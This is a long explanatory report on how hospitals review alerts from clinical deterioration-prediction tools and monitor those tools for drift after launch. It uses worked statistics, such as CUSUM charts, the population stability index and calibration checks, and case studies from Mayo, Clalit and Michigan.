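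| Arrangement | Who can reject the alert | Main information | Wait before a bedside response | What the hospital can record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the response team | Response team | The patient and the record | Travel time | Time of message, time of arrival, finding |
| Remote nurse | Remote nurse, then the response team | The record, then the patient | Queue, review and travel | Every alert, including dismissals and reasons |
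| Nurse who calls the doctor | Nurse, then the treating doctor | The record and the doctor's knowledge of the patient | Review and phone call | Call, decision and treatment steps |
| Bedside team | Nurse and doctor | The patient and the record | Short for the nurse, up to two hours for the huddle | Shared checklist |

### What a reviewer adds to the score

In the running example of 1,000 stays, the tool flags 24 of the 40 patients who deteriorate, along with 96 who do not. Suppose a nurse reviews all 120 and dismisses 72 of the false alarms and 3 of the true ones. The response team then hears about 45 patients, of whom 21 deteriorate. Positive predictive value rises from 20% to 47% (21 / 45), while sensitivity falls from 60% to 52.5% (21 / 40).

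At ten minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours (1,200 minutes) and save the team 75 visits. They save staff time overall if the average visit takes more than 16 minutes of staff time (1,200 / 75), or eight minutes each for a team of two.

A hospital could also reduce the number of calls at no cost by raising the alert threshold. However, 16 of the 40 patients flagged at the higher threshold in the earlier table deteriorated, compared with 21 of the 45 patients the reviewer passes on. The reviewer does better only by knowing something that the score leaves out. If the reviewer dismissed 75 of the 120 patients at random, about 9 of the remaining 45 would deteriorate. Positive predictive value would stay at 20% and sensitivity would fall to 22.5%. A reviewer who knew only the score would get much the same results.

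The nurse on the ward can give a reviewer extra information, by phone if the reviewer is remote. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites research in which nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.81. Adding signs of worry to an early warning score based on vital signs raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. Asking the nurse would probably add less when the forecast comes from a model like CONCERN, which already picks up nurses' worry.

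Martin-Loeches and Cai propose measuring the disagreement directly, for intensive care patients. One model would estimate the risk of deterioration from measurements and another from the written notes, and software would subtract the second from the first on the log-odds scale:

D = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

If the measurements imply a 30% risk and the notes imply 5%, D is about 2.1, so the odds implied by the measurements are about eight times those implied by the notes. A positive value could mean that staff missed a deterioration or noticed it without writing it down, that the notes are old, that a sensor is faulty, or that the model is wrong. A negative value means that staff sound more worried than the measurements would suggest. The proposal still needs testing with clinicians, and a large gap is meant only as a reason to reassess the patient. The list of explanations is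 useful to a human reviewer even without the score.

A review of the record can catch a mistyped oxygen reading, or an alert about a patient whom the team has just treated or who has declined intensive care. It is much less likely to catch errors caused by late entries, because a remote reviewer sees the same outdated values that the model used.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite conflicting evidence, or to stop looking for problems when it gives no alert. Most experiments test the first tendency, because showing doctors a wrong answer is easier than measuring what they fail to look for.

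In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch an AI model's errors. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the biased model had relied on reduced the drop to 9.1 points, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

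Training may not solve the problem either. In the 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 physicians who had completed a course on using AI. All received diagnostic suggestions from a language model, but for half of them, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians in this group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free suggestions. The study is small, and it had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice only against good advice.

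Neither experiment involved a deterioration score or a real patient. A wrong diagnosis also differs from a risk flag, which only tells staff to go and look. If reviewers believe a false flag, the usual result is an unnecessary visit. The second half of the definition matters more here. At St. Luke's, the nurse who described the doctor rushing in also said she found it reassuring that the tool monitored her patients while she was out of the room. Her reassurance is understandable, but it is justified only to the extent that the tool catches deterioration.

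Explanations may help more if they give staff something to check. A doctor shown a highlighted patch of an X-ray still has to judge the whole image again. Stanford's display might show that an oxygen reading contributed most to the score, and a nurse can repeat that reading in a minute. Neither Jabbour's experiment nor Stanford's pilot tested whether this difference matters.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, leading reviewers to dismiss true alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in a visit. This was an observational study in clinics, so the figure may not apply to hospital wards, though the ignored alerts at Duke suggest that alert fatigue occurs there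 too.

A reviewer's fatigue can look like an improvement. Suppose the reviewer in the example tires of false alarms and starts to dismiss 88 of the 96 false flags and 8 of the 24 true ones. The response team now gets 24 calls, of which 16 are correct. Positive predictive value has risen again, to 67%, which may well please the team. But sensitivity has fallen to 40%, and five more deteriorating patients go without a visit than before.

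Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest setting the threshold to fit an "alert budget", the number of alerts that staff can handle properly. If the hospital in the example can spare 8 hours for review instead of 20, a nurse can assess 48 patients at ten minutes each. The higher threshold flags 40 patients and would fit that budget. The middle one would leave more than half of the flagged patients unreviewed or make every review too short.

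### When review is more than a formality

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that involving a clinician is not enough for oversight. They say the clinician must also know the system, have time to assess its output, have authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. The arithmetic above is a reason to add independent information, and reviewers also need to learn how their past decisions turned out.

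Hospitals are most likely to neglect the time that a careful check needs. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded settings, cannot provide the careful oversight that current rules assume. He recommends giving them clear, limited roles, with training and continued support. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes a similar point about clinicians who face too many automatic recommendations. Unlike a remote nurse whose job is to review forecasts, a ward doctor has to fit reviews around other work. At Stanford, 14% of surveyed residents named workload as an obstacle to following the workflow.

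A competent reviewer knows how the particular tool tends to fail. NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months, then sends live alerts to a small group of physicians before wider use, its chief health informatics officer says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. The health system uses the results to design its training. A hospital could go further and have new reviewers work through past alerts, including failures that were not obvious, before telling them what happened to each patient.

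Asking reviewers how sure they are may also help. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which doctors predicted death within six months with a C statistic of 0.76 (the same as the AUROC for this kind of prediction). The C statistic rose to 0.90 when the doctors said they were confident. If the same holds for deterioration alerts, a confident dismissal deserves more trust than a hesitant one, and the hospital could send hesitant dismissals to a second reviewer.

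A reviewer should be able to dismiss an alert, and also to insist on a visit even if a senior colleague objects. Before its pilot, Stanford found that nurses and other non-physician staff often did not feel able to act when they disagreed with doctors about risk. It tried to change this by giving both groups the same alert and the same checklist. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgement when they use such tools, but a law cannot make a junior nurse comfortable phoning a consultant at night.

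Feedback requires a record of each alert's score and time, the reviewer's decision and reason, the time of any response and what happened to the patient. Much of this data already exists. *Validation is not enough* lists alert acknowledgement, time to action and the timing of escalation among the signals that hospitals can monitor without waiting for confirmed outcomes. In Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, describes a feedback loop for cases in which clinicians overrode an AI triage tool. She considers it one of the most valuable governance measures at the national virtual care service she led.

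A clinician who overrides the tool may be wrong, so the records need to follow dismissed patients too. In the example, 3 of the 75 dismissed patients (4%) deteriorate. That equals the average across all 1,000 stays and is more than double the rate among patients the tool never flagged (16 of 880, or 1.8%). Dismissed patients are therefore still at average risk, though reviewers might assume they are safe. An extra set of observations a few hours later would be a sensible precaution.

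With 3 deteriorations among 75 dismissals, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 11%. Because this range is so wide, a hospital would need many months of data to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. Reading the individual cases therefore makes more sense than ranking staff by their miss rates.

### Does oversight disappear after launch?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. The article does not name the review or its authors, so readers cannot check which deployments the review covers or what counted as "formal".

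The conclusion goes further than the finding, because a study can omit an oversight mechanism that exists. If half of all deployments had formal oversight and one in ten of those mentioned it in print, each study would have a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of 12 studies reported it would then be 0.95¹², or 54%.

Even if everything the reports do not mention was in fact absent, 12 deployments is a small sample. Zero out of 12 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 22%. That limit also assumes that the 12 deployments are typical, and published deployments probably are not, since they often come from research hospitals reporting on a pilot.

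Other reviews suggest there may be gaps in reporting. Evans's (2026) review of frameworks and reporting guidelines cites earlier work that found very low coverage of stakeholder engagement. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 5 of 18 studies reported using a formal implementation framework. One of the trials it covers, RAPIDx AI, did build feedback from doctors and nurses into its deployment.

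Kaiser's remote nurses review patients rather than the tool, so they are not quite a counterexample to Yesil's claim. A hospital can check every alert without anybody checking the tool itself. If the summary is accurate, the 12 studies show that readers of the published literature cannot learn how hospitals oversee these tools after launch, which leaves a hospital planning such a system with little to copy. An auditor could find this out for a single hospital in an afternoon by asking who reviews the tool's performance, how many hours they have for it and what they last changed.

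### The cost of waiting

Reviewing alerts before staff act can delay care for patients who are getting worse, and the length of the delay depends heavily on staffing. If 21 hospitals each produced 120 alerts a month, a single remote nurse would receive an average of 3.5 alerts an hour. At ten minutes per alert, the nurse would be busy only 58% of the time, but some alerts would still have to wait because they tend to arrive in clusters. A standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal, gives an average wait of 14 minutes before the review begins. With a second nurse, the wait falls to about one minute.

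A 24-minute delay, counting both the wait and the review, uses up 3% of a 12-hour warning but 40% of the time left when a patient is an hour from cardiac arrest. Review therefore makes most sense when the model predicts well in advance. The Kaiser programme aimed for long warnings and had lower mortality even with the review step. No study described here has randomised the same alerts to go through a reviewer or straight to the team, so nobody knows how many patients the delay harms or how many benefit from the visits that review saves.

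Hospitals can avoid part of the trade-off by routing alerts according to urgency. At St. Luke's, alerts about fast deterioration skip the remote nurse. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes two Australian hospitals that use a points score, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, to grade their responses. A low score leads to more frequent observations, and the highest scores trigger an immediate call to the emergency team. A hospital that adds a reviewer could let the top tier through and review only the middle tier. The reviewer could also read the chart while the team is on its way and call it back if the alert is clearly wrong.

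### Patients no reviewer sees

Reviewers work from a list of flagged patients, so even a perfect reviewer cannot catch the 16 in the example whom the tool missed. With the 3 patients whom reviewers wrongly dismiss, 19 of the 40 depend on staff noticing them without the tool's help. If staff find 12 of them through ordinary observation and their own concern, the hospital finds 33 of the 40. If staff have come to rely on the tool and find only 6, the hospital finds 27, although the tool's accuracy figures are unchanged.

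Scheduled observations are the first safeguard. Hospitals should be wary of reducing them because software is monitoring patients, particularly since the software depends on the values nurses record. Staff also need to be able to call the response team out of worry alone, even if the score is low. Martin-Loeches and Cai note that nurses often struggle to turn worry into a credible request for help, and that a worried nurse paired with a reassured doctor is a recognised precursor of failed escalation. A low score could make that conversation harder, so the policy should state that a low score is no reason to refuse a call.

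Patients and families can also prompt a review. NHS England began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024, after the death of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who developed sepsis in hospital and whose parents had raised concerns about her condition. Under the rule, hospitals ask patients or their families every day how the patient is doing. Staff, patients and families can all ask a different team for an urgent review at any hour. A mother may notice that her child is confused hours before anyone enters it in the record, and she can ask for a review whatever the tool's score.

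Hospitals can test whether these routes still work by counting the calls that worried staff or families make to the response team without a prior alert. If that number falls after a hospital introduces a tool, the tool may be flagging the same patients earlier, or people may have stopped looking for signs of deterioration. Reading the records of patients who deteriorated without any alert would help show which explanation is right.

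## How can a hospital tell that a tool's performance has declined?

To detect a decline, a hospital needs to count how many deteriorating patients the tool finds and misses over weeks or months. A nurse who reviews alerts one at a time can reject a wrong one, but she is unlikely to notice that the tool now finds 50% of deteriorating patients when it used to find 60%. Even if the software hasn't changed, its performance can decline because of drift, which is the usual cause. Drift is a change over time in the tool's inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in the relation between the two.

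Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the standard definitions of three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but patients with the same inputs still have the same risk, as when a ward starts to admit older people. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common but patients who have it look the same as before, as with influenza in winter. In concept drift, the risk changes for patients with the same inputs. Each definition assumes that everything else stays constant, which rarely happens in a hospital. People looking for a fault therefore usually need a more practical list of causes.

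### Where drift comes from

Sometimes only the data feed has changed. Control Tower, a model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, uses troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The team noticed that troponin tests seemed to be getting less frequent. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) attributes this to a new laboratory code for the test that had not existed in the training data. Linking the new code to the old input solved the problem.

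Recording habits are harder to check because every value in the record can be correct. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so an old result lowered the score. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect, but it excluded moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem arises. If the unit did fewer routine blood tests, its patients would get lower risk scores even if their health had not changed.

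Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this weakness by deleting the last 12 hours of measurements from intensive care records. Compared with deleting the same number at random, this reduced the performance of a model that used the timing and frequency of measurements more than four times as much as that of a model that used only their values and trends. The study predicted death in intensive care rather than deterioration on a ward, but it is a reason to monitor a tool like CONCERN closely after any change in how nurses record observations, because CONCERN relies mainly on those recording habits.

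A tool's performance can also decline when its patients change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a US Veterans Health Administration model that predicts hospitalisation and death. Between 2016 and 2021, the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value fell and its false-positive rate rose, with the sharpest changes during the pandemic. One cause was a fall in the combined rate of hospitalisation and death.

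A rarer outcome lowers positive predictive value even if the model is no worse, but it does not by itself raise the false-positive rate. The increase in that rate at the Veterans Health Administration therefore suggests that the patients had also changed in other ways, which is consistent with the shifts in key patient characteristics that the study found.

Treatment practices can change even when the patient population doesn't. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* found that one three-drug combination for high blood pressure became more common during the study, while an older two-drug combination became less common. A model that treats being prescribed a drug as a sign of severe disease may misjudge patients once doctors prescribe that drug more freely.

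Some of these changes reverse on their own. In *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023), the distributions of lactate and albumin, a blood protein, differed from those in the training data in 2021 but not in 2023. A hospital that rebuilt its model around the 2021 patients might have had to rebuild it again two years later.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model estimates the risk of hospitalisation over the next year from 48 inputs, including the latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and tested it on data from the following year. It then put the model into use, with software that monitored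 the inputs.

In mid-2023 the software detected that LDH values no longer matched the training data. Staff investigated and found that Clalit had switched to a new LDH testing kit across the whole organisation in March. The shift grew gradually over the next 18 months, probably because the model uses each patient's last result and some patients go a long time between tests.

Noori and colleagues report that Clalit reran the model at three-month intervals, with and without a correction to the values. Without the correction, the predicted risk would have moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients by 18 months, and by more than one point for about 1%. A change of 0.1 points would hardly ever alter whom a nurse calls, and even a full point matters only for patients near a cut-off. The case is good evidence that monitoring can find a change in a laboratory method, but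 much weaker evidence that doing so protected patients. The same change in method could have done serious harm with a model that relied heavily on LDH.

The software also took several months to detect a change that the people who ordered the kits already knew about. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends using advance knowledge of clinical and technical changes to plan adjustments. For a change like this one, the laboratory could email the team that runs the model, which would be quicker than any statistical test.

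### A sepsis model during the pandemic

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about possible sepsis. In April 2020, the committee that governs clinical AI there switched the model off because it was raising too many false alerts. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the false alerts to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, an inpatient with a fever might well have had a bacterial infection, but once the wards filled with Covid-19 patients, many had a fever because of the virus.

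Suppose that, among 100 patients with a certain combination of fever, fast pulse and fast breathing, 30 used to have bacterial sepsis and now only 10 do. The model still gives each of them a 30% risk, so it predicts 30 cases when there are only 10, even though its input data are accurate and complete. This change in how the inputs relate to the outcome is called concept drift. The hospital would also have had more patients with that combination than before, and this shift in the inputs would have added to the number of alerts.

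Digital Health Insights conflates this episode with the Michigan study that found the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. That study used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain its result. The model was inaccurate before it drifted, so a hospital that monitored only for change since launch would have compared the model's 2020 performance with a poor baseline.

The committee had a visible problem to act on, because people complain when they get thousands of unwanted alerts. If the pandemic had made the scores too low instead, the phones would have received few alerts, and the hospital might have taken much longer to notice.

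### Checks that need no outcomes

The earliest warnings come from the data feed. A hospital can check every few minutes whether the model is running, whether each input is arriving and how old the values are. Control Tower runs about 80,000 times a day, so a count of zero is an obvious sign of failure. Its error log records an expired security certificate, a server reboot that nobody had told the team about, and a reorganised table of diagnosis codes that broke a query. Software can detect most such faults, but checking that values arrive on time will not detect one with the wrong meaning, such as a result from Clalit's new kit.

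The next check compares the recent distribution of each input with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common method, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For yes-or-no inputs, the chi-square test compares counts. Hospitals should also check the age of each value and the share of values that are missing in the same way, as BEACON's scores show. They also need a fixed baseline. If they compare each fortnight only with the one before, a slow change like Clalit's can continue for a year without any single step looking unusual.

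Input checks raise many alarms about changes that hardly affect the score, and they can miss changes in which inputs occur together. For example, the average age and heart rate on a ward may stay the same while fast heart rates become less common in younger patients and more common in older ones. Input checks cannot detect pure concept drift, because the inputs do not change.

A model's scores and alert volume reflect how it weights its inputs, so they show whether a drifting input affects its output. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts before and during the pandemic, which did not require establishing who had sepsis. Alert counts need to be compared with the number of patients, though. If a hospital postpones planned surgery and its patient count falls from 1,000 to 700 while alerts rise from 120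 to 150, the number of alerts grows by 25%, but the rate rises from 12 to 21 alerts per 100 patients.

Alert settings also affect how many alerts a tool sends and how accurate it appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at one regional health system. In a simulation of muting, where an alert blocks further alerts for a while, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and they blocked alerts that would have come closer to its onset. A hospital that lengthens its muting period may therefore see fewer alerts and worse measured accuracy even though the model hasn't changed.

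Even a real change in the scores may mean either that the model is wrong or that patients are sicker and the higher scores are correct.

### Measuring a shift in the scores

The population stability index measures how far a distribution has moved. Health IT Answers' *Detecting Model Drift in Healthcare AI* lists it among the standard tools for tracking changes over time. The user divides patients into bands and adds up, over all bands,

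(a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the share of patients in the band at baseline and a is the share now. Suppose a hospital has three risk bands.

| Risk band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | −0.10 × ln(0.875) = 0.013 |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 0.05 × ln(1.333) = 0.014 |
| High | 5% | 10% | 0.05 × ln(2) = 0.035 |

The index is about 0.06. By convention, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so a dashboard would show green. But the number of high-risk patients per 1,000 stays has doubled from 50 to 100, and so has the work for whoever responds to them.

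This shift is not due to chance. A chi-square test on the same 1,000 stays gives a statistic of 79, and anything above 6 is significant at the 5% level. The two methods give different results because the chi-square statistic grows with the number of patients, while the index measures only the size of the shift. The index's limit of 0.1 is also a rule of thumb that doesn't account for which patients moved. With 80,000 scores a day, though, a significance test will flag shifts too small to matter. It is sensible to use both methods and also to plot the share of patients above the alert threshold, because the response team will notice changes in that share.

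### Two years at the Mayo Clinic

Faust describes this monitoring in unusual detail. The Control Tower team spent six months building a web application to track the model's 126 inputs, its scores, missing values and number of runs. Four people took month-long turns checking the application every Monday and Thursday. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The person who built the model was not on the rota because their job was to retrain it if necessary.

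The opening screen shows two weeks of daily scores, next to statistics that compare them with the training data. Staff can then view the inputs, ranked by how much each affects the model's predictions, and investigate shifts in the most important ones first. The application also keeps a full history since launch so that staff can look for slower changes.

Most of the errors the team recorded came from the surrounding computer systems. The main database became unresponsive every night during updates, and one morning in January 2022 a delayed update caused errors in the scores. During the pandemic, Mayo furloughed some of its IT staff, and faults that normally took a day to fix took up to a week. The model was also too demanding to run every time a new laboratory result came in, so the team ran it every four hours instead and accepted that some scores would be out of date.

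Two checks a week may be enough for palliative care, where a referral can usually wait a day, but they would be far too few for a deterioration score that updates every 15 minutes. A fault just after Thursday's check could affect almost 400 runs before Monday's check. Faust recommends automatic messages when a data feed fails, and the team was planning to add automatic emails about unusual inputs and scores.

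More importantly, the team never measured the model's accuracy in routine use. Doing so required a separate data feed to record which patients received palliative care. The team had intended to build one, but other work took priority. Faust says that the application allowed the team to monitor performance successfully for two years. Without outcomes, however, the team could only infer performance from the inputs and scores, and could have missed concept drift like that seen at Michigan.

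Even the score trend can be read two ways. Faust reports that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day and calls this functionally small. If that means 0.005 percentage points, the rise comes to about 3.7 points over two years, which is large for a model whose predictions are mostly near zero. If it means 0.005% of the previous day's value, an average of 5% would have risen to only about 5.2% over the same period, which is fairly described as small.

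### How staff respond

*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, treats staff use as a separate domain of monitoring from statistical accuracy and patient outcomes. A hospital can measure staff use within days, for example from test orders. In the Swiss unit, the chance of a lactate test in the four hours after a BEACON alarm was 74%, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently, so the higher rate does not prove that the alarm prompted the test. A sudden drop towards 60% would still be worth investigating.

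In a pilot with 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the patients with the most severe disease. They may have been tired of alerts, or they may have already known how ill these patients were. Only the second reason is harmless, and a hospital cannot tell from the response rate which one applies.

Staff can also make a tool seem to perform better than it does. Nurses who trust it may keep responding promptly to its alerts after it has started to miss more patients. Their response times don't reflect those misses because the missed patients triggered no alerts.

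### Accuracy once outcomes are known

Once the hospital knows which patients deteriorated, it can calculate the tool's sensitivity and positive predictive value. How long this takes depends on the outcome being predicted. Transfers to intensive care appear in the record within hours, but a committee may need weeks to agree which patients had sepsis, and checking a model that predicts events over a year takes at least a year.

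The choice of measure affects which problems a hospital will notice. IHI describes a model for predicting heart failure readmission that met the usual standard for area under the curve, but when an oversight committee checked its high-risk flags, most were wrong. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a limit set in advance at a cancer service, where a model could stay in use as long as its area under the curve fell by no more than 0.10. Setting a limit in advance is much better than arguing about it afterwards, but this one is generous. It would let a tool that starts at 0.79, the pooled figure for the Deterioration Index, fall to 0.69.

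The AUROC also cannot detect a loss of calibration, because it depends only on how the tool ranks patients. The simplest calibration check is the observed-to-expected ratio, where the expected number of deteriorations is the sum of the predicted risks of all 1,000 patients. If that sum is 50 and 40 patients deteriorate, the ratio is 0.8, and the tool overstates risk by a quarter. With only 40 events, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.1, so one month's data cannot rule out perfect calibration.

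A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. To find them, analysts fit a line between predicted and actual risk on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated tool has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An intercept of −0.5, with the slope still at 1, means the tool overstates every patient's risk, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 13%. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a predicted 5% corresponds to an actual 11%, and a predicted 80% to an actual 73%. For a deterioration score, the error at the low end is worse, because staff don't escalate care for patients who appear to be at low risk.

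Treatment complicates all these figures, because a patient whom the response team rescues in time may count as a false alarm.

### What 40 deteriorations a month can show

The tool in the running example finds 24 of the 40 patients who deteriorate in a month, a sensitivity of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 75%. If sensitivity is 52% the next month, the tool may have got worse, or the drop may be due to chance differences between the two months' patients.

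A hospital could test each month whether sensitivity has fallen below 60%, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If true sensitivity dropped to 50%, each monthly test would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop. A single test with an 80% chance of detecting it would need around 150 deteriorations, or almost four months of data.

Control charts make the monthly decision less arbitrary. The hospital plots the number of missed patients each month and investigates if it goes more than three standard deviations above its usual level. Here the usual level is 16 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so the limit is just over 25. The chart rarely raises a false alarm and responds well to a sudden failure, but it is slow to detect a moderate decline. If sensitivity fell to 50% and the tool missed 20 patients a month, the chart would take about two years, on average, to raise an alarm.

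A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence forward. Each month, the hospital adds the number of missed patients above the usual level, minus a small allowance for chance, and never lets the total go below zero. With an allowance of half a standard deviation (1.5) and an alarm at four standard deviations (12.4), five invented months might look like this:

| Month | Patients missed | Added (missed − 16 − 1.5) | Running total |
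|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

No month comes near the control chart's limit of 25, but the running total crosses 12.4 in month five. On average, this CUSUM would take about six months to detect a fall to 50%. By then, the tool would have missed about 24 more patients than at its old sensitivity. Lowering the CUSUM's limit would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

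Counting every score as a separate observation does not solve the problem. BEACON produced 223,840 records in the Swiss pilot, but they came from 212 patients, and a second score for the same patient five minutes later adds little information. Noori and colleagues therefore resampled whole patients when they calculated their intervals. Hospitals can find missed patients more efficiently by starting from lists of cardiac arrests, deaths and transfers to intensive care, and checking whether the tool had given any warning, than by reading more charts at random. Of the 880 patients the tool never flagged, 16 deteriorated, so a random sample of 100 of their charts would include about two such cases.

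### False alarms and small groups

A hospital gets more false alarms as it checks more inputs or checks them more often. Control Tower's historical display turns an input red if a test for drift gives a p-value below 0.05. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance if nothing had changed. Dividing 0.05 by 126 gives a cut-off of 0.0004, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in one round of checks to 5% or less. The stricter cut-off also makes real shifts harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that limit the proportion of false alarms among all alarms and allow for continuous checking.

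A simpler approach is to treat alerts as drift only when they form a pattern. In *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, a laboratory used AI to look for leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow samples. It decided beforehand to count drift only if at least five samples on the same day were off in the same direction. Over six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered a drift alert, but they never met this rule, and most of the alerts came from unusual samples. A hospital ward could use a similar rule for its tool's inputs, though it might need a different number of samples.

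Subgroups make it harder to detect declines without raising false alarms. An average can hide a serious failure in a small group, as happened with an Epic model that predicts missed outpatient appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. The model predicted too many missed appointments at other times of day, but for evening appointments it predicted 32% when patients missed 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of nearly three million predictions, so this error barely affected the overall figures.

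Most hospitals have far less data than that. If 10 of the month's 40 deteriorating patients belong to one ethnic group and the tool finds 6 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 26% to 88%. The Swiss team used a CUSUM to track the gap in BEACON's AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The gap reached 0.31 in one period, compared with 0.06 over the whole pilot, and the CUSUM briefly crossed its warning limit. The researchers attributed the spike to small numbers of patients. They had also estimated normal variation from only the first two periods, which is a weak basis for any limit. Pooling six or twelve months of data would give steadier results for small groups, but a real problem would take longer to detect.

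Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed, then tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin it set in advance, and finally identifies which patients are affected. Setting the margin beforehand stops people from explaining away each bad month.

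However, the tool passes such a test unless the data show a decline, and 40 deteriorations a month are often too few to show one. A hospital could instead require evidence that sensitivity is still above a minimum. If the minimum is 50% and measured sensitivity stays at 60%, the hospital needs about 93 deteriorations, a little over two months of data, before the whole 95% interval lies above the minimum. The formal tests also assume that patients within each period are independent, which is doubtful on a ward during an outbreak. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the shortage of confirmed outcomes as an open problem.

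Few hospitals are close to this standard. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation. IHI's minimum, which a small hospital could manage with a spreadsheet, is a fixed schedule, a list of required measures, and thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation.

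### Investigate before changing the model

An alarm shows that something has changed, but it may not be the model. The hospital should start with the quickest checks, which are whether the model ran as often as usual, whether any input went missing or became outdated, and whether someone altered the alert threshold or the muting period. It should then ask the laboratory, the IT department and the wards what they have changed recently. The hospital should also confirm that it still counts outcomes in the same way, since Epic's reported AUROC for the Deterioration Index fell by 0.09 when the company changed its counting method.

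Retraining too early can build a data fault into the model. If Mayo had retrained Control Tower while troponin results were going missing, the new model could have learned a false link between a missing test and the need for palliative care. Its predictions would then have worsened again once someone repaired the feed. Faust uses a similar example to argue against models that update automatically.

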